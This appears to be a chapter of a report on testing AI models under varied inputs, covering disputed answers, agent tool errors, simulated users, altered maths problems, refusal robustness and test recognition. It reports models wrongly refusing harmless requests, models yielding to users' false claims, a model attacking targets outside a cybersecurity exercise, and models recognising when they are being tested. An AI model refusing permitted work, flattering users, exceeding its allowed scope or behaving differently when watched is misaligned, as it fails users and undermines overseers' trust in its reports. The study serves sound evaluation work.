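Because the researchers disputed only correct answers, every change lowered accuracy. The same models might also have used sound objections to fix mistakes. The University of Arizona's *Study* (2026) provides some evidence on this from seven older models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Four corrected their errors every time they had a second chance. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to affirm false statements that a user repeated, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the least likely. All seven did worse on obscure topics.

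Some of the models in the Arizona study also alternated between accepting and rejecting the same false statement. A test that stops after one objection or records only the final answer would miss this. DeepSeek-R1 appeared to be the easiest to persuade, but mainly because the researchers could not reliably interpret its sarcastic replies.

Other comparisons are hard to use because they omit important details. In Stuff (2026), a researcher describes tests based on films and novels in which Claude resisted falsehoods best and Gemini and DeepSeek did worst. Without the model versions, a buyer cannot tell whether the ranking applies to any model now on sale.

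Whether a model's tendency to change disputed answers helps or harms users also depends on how often they dispute correct answers and how often they dispute incorrect ones. Suppose a model gives 900 correct and 100 incorrect answers. When users dispute its answers, it abandons 30% of the correct ones and fixes 80% of the incorrect ones. If users dispute 10% of the correct answers and half of the incorrect ones, the model loses 27 correct answers and gains 40, so accuracy rises from 90% to 91.3%. If users dispute half of the correct answers as well, it loses 135 and gains 40, and accuracy falls to 80.5%.

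An evaluator should report both the share of correct answers that the model abandons without good reason and the share of incorrect answers that it fixes after a sound correction. A model that always agreed with the user would do as badly as possible on the first measure and very well on the second. Repeating some questions without any objection also helps, because a few answers will change between runs anyway.

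### Varying what an agent reads

Most of an agent's inputs come from sources other than the user. Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to move a booking from Tuesday to Wednesday for a fee of no more than £50. The evaluator can vary the inputs while keeping the goal and the correct outcome the same.

| Input | Variation | What has to stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| User behaviour | The customer gives the booking number only when asked, or raises another question halfway through | The request, the facts and the £50 limit |
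| Tool errors | The first search for flights times out, and the second works | The task is still possible |
| Interface details | A field is called "dep_date" instead of "departure_date" | The instructions for the tool match the new name |
| Retrieved text | The search returns five pages about baggage along with the page on fees | The correct fee is still there |

Customer-service tests such as *τ-bench* make this easier because they score the result of the agent's actions. *τ-bench* compares the records in a database at the end of the conversation with the expected records, so the same scoring works even if the agent takes a different route or words its replies differently. A test that required a fixed sequence of steps would wrongly fail an agent that sensibly retried a search.

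Some variations change the correct outcome, so the evaluator needs a new answer key for them. If every search times out, the agent cannot make the booking and should tell the customer so. A tool may also complete a booking and then return an error. An agent that immediately tries again could charge the customer twice, so the evaluator has to check for duplicate bookings as well as for a Wednesday flight.

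Evaluators should change one kind of input at a time before combining changes. They should also cause tool errors at the same points for every agent, because random errors may by chance affect one agent more than another. An agent that succeeds on 60% of unchanged tasks and 54% of those with tool errors has kept 90% of its success rate, which is easier to compare across agents than 54% alone.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) treats robustness as one of four parts of reliability, along with consistency between runs, how predictable failures are, and how much harm they do. It tests robustness to tool faults, changes in the agent's environment and reworded requests. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that recent gains in agents' abilities have brought only small improvements in reliability. This is a good reason to report robustness alongside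 the success rate instead of assuming that the two rise together.

Small effects on single steps can also add up over a long task. If an agent needs 20 steps, gets each one right 99% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, it completes 82% of its tasks. At 98% per step, it completes 67%. The instability that Zhang and colleagues found in single questions might therefore cause many failures in agents, which read a lot of irrelevant text. They did not test agents, though, and a real agent can notice and undo some of its mistakes.

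### How closely simulated users resemble real ones

Laban and colleagues' test and *τ-bench* both use a language model to play the user, because hundreds of conversations with real people would be slow and expensive. Mehri, Laban and colleagues compared 24 such simulators with real users in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (May 2026). They extracted the user's goal from each of 5,000 coding conversations and 5,000 writing conversations in WildChat, then had each simulator pursue the same goals in new conversations with an assistant.

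A language model described the user's behaviour in every conversation, including how the user made requests, gave background information and reacted to replies. Mehri and colleagues grouped similar descriptions into 500 clusters. If $P$ gives the share of real conversations in each cluster and $Q$ the share of simulated ones, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them is

$$\text{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q),$$

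where $\text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) = \sum_c P(c)\log\frac{P(c)}{M(c)}$ adds up the differences over the clusters $c$. The divergence is zero if real and simulated users behave in the same ways equally often, and it grows as they differ. As a baseline, Mehri and colleagues compared the real users with other real users who had similar goals.

| Compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
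| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| humanlm-opinion | 0.247 | 0.531 |
| UserLM-8b | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.469 | 0.615 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.608 | 0.660 |

Even the closest simulator's divergence was about nine times the baseline for coding and twenty times for writing. UserLM-8b and humanlm-opinion are small models trained to imitate users. On coding, humanlm-opinion matched the best commercial models. UserLM-8b's result for writing looks better than it should because its training data came from WildChat and overlaps with the test. Larger general-purpose models were not always closer to real users. On both tasks, Llama 3.1 8B had a lower divergence than Llama 3.3 70B.

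Part of the gap may arise because WildChat's users talked to OpenAI's models, while the simulators talked to Qwen3.5-122B. People respond differently to different replies, so even a perfect simulator might not have reached the baseline. The simulators came fairly close to real users in how they made requests and gave context. They differed more in style and in the purpose of each message, such as asking, confirming or giving information, which partly depend on what the assistant has just said.

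The gap affects tests in two ways. A simulator may leave out things that real users do, so the evaluation doesn't test how an agent handles them. It may also do things that real users rarely do, and failures on those inputs make an agent look worse than it would in real use. An agent's success rate with simulated customers therefore poorly predicts its success rate with real ones. Comparisons between agents are safer if all of them face the same simulator, but they can still mislead. For example, a simulated customer who always states the request politely and completely would hide the advantage of an agent that is good at asking for missing details.

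Laban and colleagues expect their simulation to understate the losses in real conversations, because their simulated user stays on topic and always supplies everything the model needs. That is plausible when users reveal a task piece by piece. But many users state the whole task at once, and the test does not measure how many. Forecasting the losses for a product would require weighting the two cases by how often they occur in its logs.

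Changing the simulator is an inexpensive way to check whether a ranking of agents stays the same. Scores in Suh and Chang's study varied with the simulated user, so an evaluator should use at least two simulators that behave differently. Mehri and colleagues found that combining simulators with complementary behaviour came closer to real users than either one alone. An evaluator can also script common behaviour that the simulators miss, such as a customer who answers a question with only "yes", and try the leading agents with a few dozen real people before relying on the result.

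## Testing altered problems and unfamiliar subject matter

A model that handles typos, dialects and pasted notes can still fail because the problem is new to it. Some new problems closely resemble a familiar one, and the model may answer the familiar one instead. Others concern subjects, sources or events that its training data barely covered.

An evaluator can alter the pencil question (3 for £2, so 12 cost £8) in several ways.

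| Change | Altered question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| New numbers | Pencils are 4 for £2. How much do 12 cost? | £6 |
| Reversed condition | Pencils are 2 for £3. How much do 12 cost? | £18 |
| Irrelevant clause | Pencils are 3 for £2, and five of them are a bit short. How much do 12 cost? | £8 |
| Extra condition | Pencils are 3 for £2, with 25% off orders above £5. How much do 12 cost? | £6 |
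| Contradiction | Pencils are 3 for £2, and 3 pencils cost £5. How much do 12 cost? | There isn't one |

Altered versions of famous puzzles allow a sharper test. In one puzzle, a farmer must take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds only one of them at a time, without leaving the goat alone with either of the others. The solution takes seven crossings. If the boat is changed to hold all three, one crossing is enough, but a model whose training data included the original hundreds of times may still list seven.

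### A memorised solution applied to the wrong problem

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from probability. Ten people sit at a round table, and three of them are chosen at random to give a presentation. The task is to find the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 possible groups of three, and 10 of these groups sit in consecutive seats, so the answer is 1/12.

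In the altered version, the three people present in a specific order. The task is now to find the probability that the first presenter sits next to the second and the second next to the third. There are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ways to choose the presenters in order. The second presenter can be any of the ten people, and the other two must be the people sitting on either side, in either order. That gives 20 arrangements, so the probability is 20/720, or 1/36.

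Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, restated the new conditions correctly. It then reasoned that all three people must sit consecutively, and gave the old answer of 1/12. This is true but incomplete reasoning, because the second presenter must also be in the middle. The reply contains no sign of doubt, and a reader who remembered the original problem might well accept it. Over 20 attempts, the model was right half the time, and about three of its ten mistakes were of this kind.

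### New numbers and irrelevant clauses

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known early test of this sort in *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 school maths problems from GSM8K into templates, generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers, and tested 25 models. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. On the original questions, 21 of the models scored above the middle of their range on the new versions. One explanation is that some of the original questions were in the training data.

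The researchers also added clauses that seem relevant but don't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. On problems like this, accuracy fell by more than 65% for Phi-3-mini, a small model, and also fell a lot for o1-preview, one of the strongest models then available.

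Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were replicating reasoning steps from their training data and could not reason logically. The evidence from changing the numbers is weaker than it first appeared. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-evaluated 20 open models with a statistical method that accounts for differences in question difficulty. Only eight showed a significant change under the original prompt format. The new versions also contained larger numbers than GSM8K does, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had meant to keep the ranges similar, so harder arithmetic may explain part of the drop. Of the eight models, some had trouble keeping track of which value belonged to which name, and others had trouble with the arithmetic.

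Later evidence also counts against the general conclusion. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about fluid flow. Models could not have copied this new result from their training data.

### Changes that need a new method

Huang and colleagues separated two kinds of alteration that earlier tests had mixed. They took 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a set of American competition problems, and had 12 PhD students write two altered versions of each. The first version can still be solved with the original method, while the second changes the text as little as possible but requires a different, harder method. Both versions have a different correct answer from the original, and a second person checked every problem. The table shows accuracy for seven of the 18 models.

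| Model | Original | Same method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.1% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

The top three models, which reason at length before answering, scored almost as well on altered problems as on the originals when the old method still worked. They scored 14 to 16 points lower when the problems needed a new method. By early 2025, changing the numbers in a problem had largely stopped lowering the scores of models of this kind.

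Memorising test items can raise a model's score. MetaMath-13B, a small model specialised in maths, scored 32.3% on problems from MATH's training portion and 7.3% on altered versions that can be solved by the same method. On problems from the test portion, it scored 5.2% on the originals and 7.8% on the altered versions. Its higher score on the original training problems came almost entirely from having seen those exact problems.

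Memorisation in the stronger models was harder to spot. For 15 of the 18 models, fewer than 10% of errors simply repeated the original problem's answer, so an evaluator who searches only for that answer will miss most cases of memorisation. One original problem, for example, required every integer that satisfies an equation, and the altered one required only the smallest. In 5 of 20 attempts, o1-mini found that 10 and 13 both satisfy the new equation and gave both as its answer. Huang and colleagues attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorised methods or goals, but they read only 20 errors for each model, so these shares are rough.

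Giving the models the original problem and its solution as a worked example helped nearly every model when the same method applied to the altered problem. When it did not, the example led the large commercial models to correct many of their mistakes but make nearly as many new ones, and most models gained less than five points overall. A helpdesk assistant that looks up the most similar past case before answering could go wrong in the same way.

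### Results from 2026

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) tests stronger models on problems from AIME, the American maths competition, presented in 13 altered forms, some with the text laid out in a snaking path. The answers stay the same, so it tests how models handle an unfamiliar form more than an altered problem. GPT-5.4's score fell 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell 8%, though Gemini scored 99% when the text snaked horizontally and only 65% when it snaked vertically. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell 52%, but it refused most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols, so that figure is a poor measure of its mathematical ability.

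Altering inputs can still lower a leading model's score outside maths. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) tests whether models can predict what a short program will do with a given input. GPT-5.2 scored 99.1% on the inputs in a public benchmark, but its score fell by about a fifth on changed inputs. Gemini 3 Pro did slightly better on the changed inputs than on the original ones, so it is unlikely that the changed inputs were simply harder. Memorised answers would explain both GPT-5.2's near-perfect score and its drop, though the model may have some other weakness that the changed inputs happened to expose.

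Some of the changed inputs made the program crash, so that the correct prediction was an error. Gemini 3 Pro recognised that an error would occur in only 50.7% of these cases. Tests with no normal answer are worth including for this reason. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026), a November study of maths problems, uses alterations that contradict the rest of the problem, to which the right response is that no solution exists. It takes problems that a model always solves in their original form, alters them in seven ways, and looks at the largest loss. If $a_0$ is accuracy on the original and $a_\phi$ accuracy on alteration $\phi$, the loss is

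$$\Delta = \max_{\phi}\,(a_0 - a_\phi).$$

The model's success on a problem counts as robust if $\Delta$ is at most 10 points and as spurious if $\Delta$ is at least 25 points. Values in between get no label. If a model solves every form of the pencil question except the contradictory one, which it always gets wrong, its success would therefore count as spurious.

### Humanity's First Exam

Humanity's First Exam, which Google DeepMind published on 24 November, is the most demanding recent test of consistency, although its questions are very easy. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on 544 prompts in 20 categories, including arithmetic, following instructions and counting objects in pictures. One prompt shows several coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

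The prompts form 136 families of four. Each family has one seed prompt and three variations that, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, change the wording, objects or layout but keep the underlying logic. Kelly and colleagues began with failures that people had posted on social media, used them to work out a list of separate skills, and then wrote new seeds for each skill. A seed had to meet three requirements:

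- It tests a single skill.
- At least one of five models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the Pro and Flash-Lite versions of Gemini 3.1) got it wrong at least once in four attempts.
- Reviewers judged it easy to explain, solvable without expertise, and absurd for a leading model to fail.

In addition, at least three of four human raters had to answer each seed in the final set correctly.

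The main score, family pass^4, is the share of families in which the model gets all 16 answers right, four on each of the family's four prompts. Family pass@4 measures the ceiling, which Faisal describes as solving a family at least once. Kelly and colleagues call the difference between the two scores the Family Reliability Gap.

The models answered each prompt six times, so the score has to be an estimate. If a model got prompt $i$ right $c_i$ times out of six, the pass^k formula from *τ-bench*, applied to each prompt in turn, would give the family a score of

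$$\prod_{i=1}^{4} \binom{c_i}{4}\Big/\binom{6}{4}.$$

A single wrong answer among the 24 would cut this from 1 to 1/3.

The top five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right and reached 100% on family pass@4, but they averaged 85.8% on family pass^4. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on that measure with 92.4%. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5%, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%. The gap between family pass@4 and family pass^4 ranged from 7.6 points for GPT-6.2 Astra to 80.1 points.

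The 85.8% average is higher than the single-attempt scores would lead one to expect, and it does not mean that one answer in seven was wrong. Astra got 97.8% of single attempts right. If its errors had been spread evenly across all prompts, it would have got all 16 answers right in only $0.978^{16}$, or 70%, of families. It did so in 92.4%, so its errors must be concentrated in a small number of families, equivalent to about ten failed families out of 136. A user would find Astra dependable on most of these tasks and repeatedly wrong on a few.

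The scores also don't estimate how often a model fails in everyday use, because the exam excludes every seed that all five models answered correctly every time. Suppose the writers drafted 1,000 easy questions and kept the 100 that at least one of the five models got wrong. A new model that failed 10 of those and none of the other 900 would have a failure rate of 10% on the exam and 1% on all 1,000 drafts. The selection may also affect the ranking, since a new model could share weaknesses with one of the five made by the same company.

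The human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the top models' 96% to 98%. This average is not comparable with family pass^4 either, and people might also do worse than it suggests if they had to answer 16 fiddly questions without a mistake.

Errors of visual perception made up 73% of wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that these included misjudged positions, directions or paths (31% of wrong answers) and miscounted objects (23%). Prompts with images make up 58% of the exam, so its design explains some of this concentration. But extra reasoning also helped much less with images than with text and symbols, which suggests that the models often misread the picture before reasoning about it.

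*An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) supports the same conclusion with a harder visual test, which includes tasks such as counting faces and connected shapes. GPT-5.5 solved 9 of the 85 problems and Claude Fable 5 solved 3, while three people averaged 96.1%. An evaluator whose users send photographs should therefore not rely on results from text tests.

### Unfamiliar subjects, sources and dates

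A product's inputs can also differ from a model's training data in subject, source or time. A health assistant may get questions about pets, scanned hospital letters when its developers tested it on exam questions, or questions about a drug that regulators approved last month. Changes over time can cause the same error as altered puzzles, where the model gives a memorised answer that is no longer correct. For example, if a state moves its deadline for postal votes, the model may still give the old one.

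Researchers used to test how models handle such shifts by training them on one dataset and testing them on another. *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) did this with BOSS, a benchmark of 20 datasets across five tasks. For each task, one large dataset is used for training and three others for testing. For example, models trained to judge sentiment in Amazon reviews are also tested on tweets and film reviews. Yuan and colleagues chose test sets that differed in content from the training set and on which models trained on that set did clearly worse.

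That design suits a model that learns a task from one known dataset. A current language model may have been trained on the reviews, the tweets and published discussions of both, so nobody outside the company that built it can say which of the four datasets is unfamiliar to it. Even a developer with full access to the training data would have trouble, because searching for a test question's exact wording will not find a translation of it or a forum post that explains the solution with different numbers. Whether a question is held out is therefore often a matter of degree. Choosing test sets partly because models do badly on them also favours material that is difficult for reasons other than unfamiliarity.

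More recent tests use material that the model is unlikely to have seen, such as new questions modelled on an old test. GSM1K (2024) imitates GSM8K in style and difficulty. If a model scores much higher on GSM8K than on GSM1K, it has probably memorised some of the GSM8K questions. The comparison works only if the two sets are equally hard, which people can check by solving samples of both.

Evaluators can also use material published after the model's training cutoff, the date when its developer stopped collecting data. LiveCodeBench (2024), for example, records the release dates of programming contest problems so that evaluators can score each model only on problems released after its cutoff. This takes little work, but newer models may soon have trained on the same questions. The 2025 AIME problems had been public for more than a year when *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* used them to test GPT-5.4.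 An evaluator also has to switch off web search, unless the product will have it, and check that a new contest has not reused an old problem.

New test questions stay useful for longer if they are kept secret. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their prompts and kept 432 private. But anyone who tests a commercial model through the company's own service has to send the company the questions, and must then rely on it to keep them private. In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a pilot intended to build trust in such tests. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes evaluations that run inside cryptographically secure environments.

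### Unfamiliar or merely harder

A model may score lower on new material because the material is harder, not because it is unfamiliar. In one GSM-Symbolic problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. Harder versions add a third price after 25 minutes, and then a 25% discount on bills above $10, which together bring the cost down to $18. Accuracy fell with each added clause, and Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as support for their view that models match patterns. But each extra step is another chance to make a mistake, however familiar the problem is.

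*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) keeps the type of problem constant and varies its depth. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 both did worse on circuit problems as the depth rose from 15 to 255. When they could run code, their success rate per step was much steadier. Running code does not make a problem more familiar, so the length of the calculation probably caused much of the original decline.

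The drop in scores on new-method problems in *MATH-Perturb* combines the effects of memorisation and greater difficulty, because those versions are harder by design. If memory of particular problems were the main cause, scores should have fallen more on problems from MATH's training portion than on those from its test portion. GPT-4o's score did fall more on the training problems (31 points against 23), but o1-mini's fell less (15 against 17). Both portions have been public for years, which weakens the comparison, but the results give no reason to attribute the whole drop to memorised methods.

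Varying the difficulty in small steps also helps. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) describes an earlier benchmark that changes the numbers at six levels, so evaluators can see whether accuracy falls as soon as the numbers change or only when they become harder to work with.

For questions of fact, the simplest check is to give the model the missing knowledge. Suppose the health company writes matched questions about an old drug and a new one, and gets these hypothetical results.

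| Who answers | Drug sold for 20 years | Drug approved last month |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant alone | 92% | 61% |
| Assistant with the drug's leaflet | 95% | 93% |
| Pharmacists with the leaflet | 97% | 96% |

The pharmacists find the two sets about equally hard, and the gap between the assistant's scores on them shrinks from 31 points to 2 once it has the leaflet, so the company should give the assistant up-to-date leaflets. If the pharmacists had also dropped to 70% on the new drug, its questions would be harder or badly written, and the company would have to fix the questions or rematch the sets before attributing the drop to the assistant.

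## Testing whether safe behaviour holds when inputs vary

A change of wording can affect whether a model helps at all. Suppose a parent asks the health assistant how much paracetamol is too much for a toddler. The assistant should answer, because the parent needs the figure to keep the child safe, but it might refuse if the parent writes "overdose" instead of "too much". It might also refuse a request in English to help forge a prescription, then agree to the same request in Spanish. A safety test with one wording per request would miss both failures.

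A test of whether safe behaviour holds when inputs vary needs both harmful and harmless requests, and it yields two error rates. The unsafe compliance rate is the share of harmful requests for which the model gives useful help. The wrongful refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses.

### Reading the two error rates together

A model that refuses everything has an unsafe compliance rate of zero and a wrongful refusal rate of 100%. Real models show a milder form of this trade-off. *Blind Refusal* (2026) cites a correlation of 0.89 across 32 models between a model's safety score and how often it refuses harmless requests.

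One measure that combines the two is Youden's J, the share of harmful requests refused minus the share of harmless requests refused:

$$J = r_{\text{harmful}} - r_{\text{harmless}}.$$

J is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the refusal rate on harmless ones. A model that refuses 95% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones has a J of 0.90, while one that refuses 98% of harmful requests and 60% of harmless ones has a J of 0.38. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test built from biological research prompts, shows how far J can differ from the plain refusal rate. Grok 4.20 had a higher J than Claude Opus 4.7 although it refused about half as often. Kimi K2.6 refused most often, but its J was close to zero.

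J gives both errors equal weight, which may not suit a product. Suppose a service receives a million messages, of which 1,000 are harmful, and an update cuts unsafe compliance from 10% to 5% but raises wrongful refusals from 1% to 2%. The update prevents 50 harmful replies and adds 9,990 wrongful refusals. That is worthwhile if the harmful replies could lead to deaths, but probably not if they are only crude.

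The wrongful refusal rate also depends heavily on the test set. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) ran public test sets on six models in August 2026. The table gives the share of requests that each model refused.

| Model | XSTest (harmless) | OR-Bench-Hard (harmless) | FalseReject (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% | 59.7% |
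| Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% | 71.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% | 94.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% | 91.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% | 82.2% |

These figures include only the model's own refusals. For Opus 5, a separate classifier run by the provider blocked another 34.6% of HarmBench requests and 13.0% of FalseReject requests, bringing the totals to 94.3% and 28.7%. An evaluator who overlooked the classifier would judge Opus 5 to be less safe and more helpful than it is for its users.

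XSTest is now too easy to distinguish between these models. Harder test sets still can, but some of the requests they label harmless are debatable. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from OR-Bench in which the user asks for an email resembling a phishing attempt, to learn the warning signs. The paper contrasts this with an XSTest question about stabbing a balloon, which nobody could reasonably refuse to answer.

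The harder sets also do not show how often models refuse ordinary users. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test on 100,000 English prompts from WildChat. The open-weight model Beam refused 2.3% of them, Nemotron 3 Ultra 2.7% and GPT-OSS-120B 4.3%, and some of those refusals may have been justified. Beam had been more cautious than other models on harmless requests about sensitive subjects, but this caution did not carry over to general use.

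### The same request in five forms

*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured how refusals vary with wording. The researchers put each of 370 harmful requests into five forms: the original English, a paraphrase, Chinese, a mixture of Chinese and English, and an indirect question. Every model received the same prompts. A judge model decided separately whether each reply refused and whether it gave usable harmful help.

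The first four columns of figures show unsafe compliance. The last column shows the share of 250 harmless XSTest requests that a model answered in their original form but refused in at least one other form.

| Model | Original wording | Average of five forms | Worst single form | At least one form | New wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 8.8% | 13.5% | 16.8% | 6.0% |
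| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 5.8% | 7.0% | 12.4% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 13.9% | 15.1% | 20.5% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 10.2% | 14.9% | 27.8% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 25.1% | 18.0% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that testing a single wording underestimates unsafe compliance. This is true if we count the harmful requests that get an unsafe reply in at least one form, which is the right measure for a claim that the model handles a request safely however a user puts it. But for three of the five models, the average over the five forms is lower than the original score. If people used the forms equally often, the original wording would overstate how often those three models gave harmful help. An evaluator forecasting ordinary use needs the average, weighted by how often each form occurs.

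Chance explains little of the difference between forms. When Zhou and colleagues sent the original wording to two of the models five times, with random word choice turned off, no safe reply became unsafe. Some variants lost the harmful intent, especially the indirect questions, only 82.4% of which kept it. Excluding the variants that lost this intent lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's figure only from 27.8% to 25.9%.

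A lower refusal rate did not always come with more unsafe compliance. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 71.4% of the original requests and 58.6% of the Chinese ones, yet its unsafe compliance fell from 14.9% to 7.8%. In many of its Chinese replies, the model evidently neither refused nor helped. The 256-token limit may also have cut some replies off before they reached anything harmful. An evaluator who counted only refusals would have reported that the model was less safe in Chinese.

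These five models date from 2025 or earlier, and other kinds of behaviour may be steadier. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested four models on 262 reworded dilemmas, such as whether to bring a dog or a watercolour in from the rain first. It found no reliable shift in their average choices, though changes on individual dilemmas could have cancelled each other out.

### Earlier messages, instructions, tone and language

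A neutral earlier question can change whether a model complies with a request. Jordan wrote 60 questions asking for a critical opinion about real institutions, such as which institution of a given kind offers the worst value. Nine models received each question on its own and after a neutral factual question on the same topic. Asking the factual question first lowered compliance in all nine models, by 3.7 to 34.5 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro's compliance fell from 24.7% to 0.7%.

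Neither rate is clearly better, because a model may reasonably decline to name a worst institution. The inconsistency still matters to a developer who has a policy on such questions. The effect did not appear on requests from public test sets, so evaluators have to check for it on their own material.

Small differences in instructions can greatly affect whether a model behaves safely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on tests and risks published with the model, describes simulated cybersecurity exercises run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, but in only 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. A test that used only the explicit version would have missed most of the problem, and many real instructions leave such limits unstated.

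Context can also change which response is right. OpenAI tests Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent. When the earlier messages make the danger clear, the evaluator should expect a different response to the last message than if it were sent alone, because giving the same response would be consistent but unsafe.

There is less evidence on tone. The studies of patients' messages found that colourful language changed medical advice, but they did not measure refusals. Evaluators could copy the design of *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025), which gives each of 2,000 harmless requests five close paraphrases. Some paraphrases change the level of formality, and others use milder or harsher keywords. Keywords are worth varying because *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) traces part of the refusals by Qwen3.5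 models to individual words.

When safety tests use languages other than English, the grader's behaviour may change as much as the model's. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) compared models before and after further training on harmless multilingual text. For one model, the share of Korean answers flagged by an automated safety classifier rose by 10.5 percentage points after the training, compared with 1.8 points for English answers. But the flagged share of Korean answers to harmless prompts also rose, by 13.1 points. Only two of the four human readers detected a rise in unsafe Korean answers.

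### Why safety evaluations are hard to compare

Beyer and colleagues argue that safety evaluation is too noisy throughout for fair comparisons. Commonly used sets have only 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and some studies test on 40 or 50 of them, often without explaining how they chose them. If a model fails on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% interval for its failure rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. The prompts are also repetitive, short, in English and limited to one turn, so even a precise result would apply to few real messages.

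Studies also use different methods, which can change their results. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack on one small model and got success rates from 71% to 85%, depending on details such as the prompt template and numerical precision. They also compared two widely used judge models on more than five million replies. Success rates differed between the judges by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% across models, so the choice of judge could reverse a comparison.

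Researchers also give practical reasons for these limits. Some attacks need hundreds of thousands of queries per prompt, so many universities cannot afford to test large sets of prompts. A small set is enough to show a large effect, and it lets researchers try ideas quickly. Researchers need to speak a language to build a test in it, and most judge models were trained mainly on English. Researchers use judge models despite their mistakes because people cannot read millions of replies.

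Limited resources are a much weaker reason for small tests of natural variation, because each reworded request needs only a reply and a grade, not a long search. Beyer and colleagues make the same point about tests of wrongful refusal. A developer who tests only ordinary rewordings has little excuse for using just 50 prompts. Zhou and colleagues' study addresses several of the criticisms, since it measures both error rates and checks the judge's grades against a person's, but it covers only 370 harmful requests in two languages and includes no conversations.

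### How often models recognise a test

Test requests can also differ from real ones by looking like tests. This is a difference in the input distribution, like a lack of Spanish questions. Kaur found that safety benchmarks resemble one another more than they resemble real queries. A model can pick up on such differences, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. The scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model in each commercial family scored highest.

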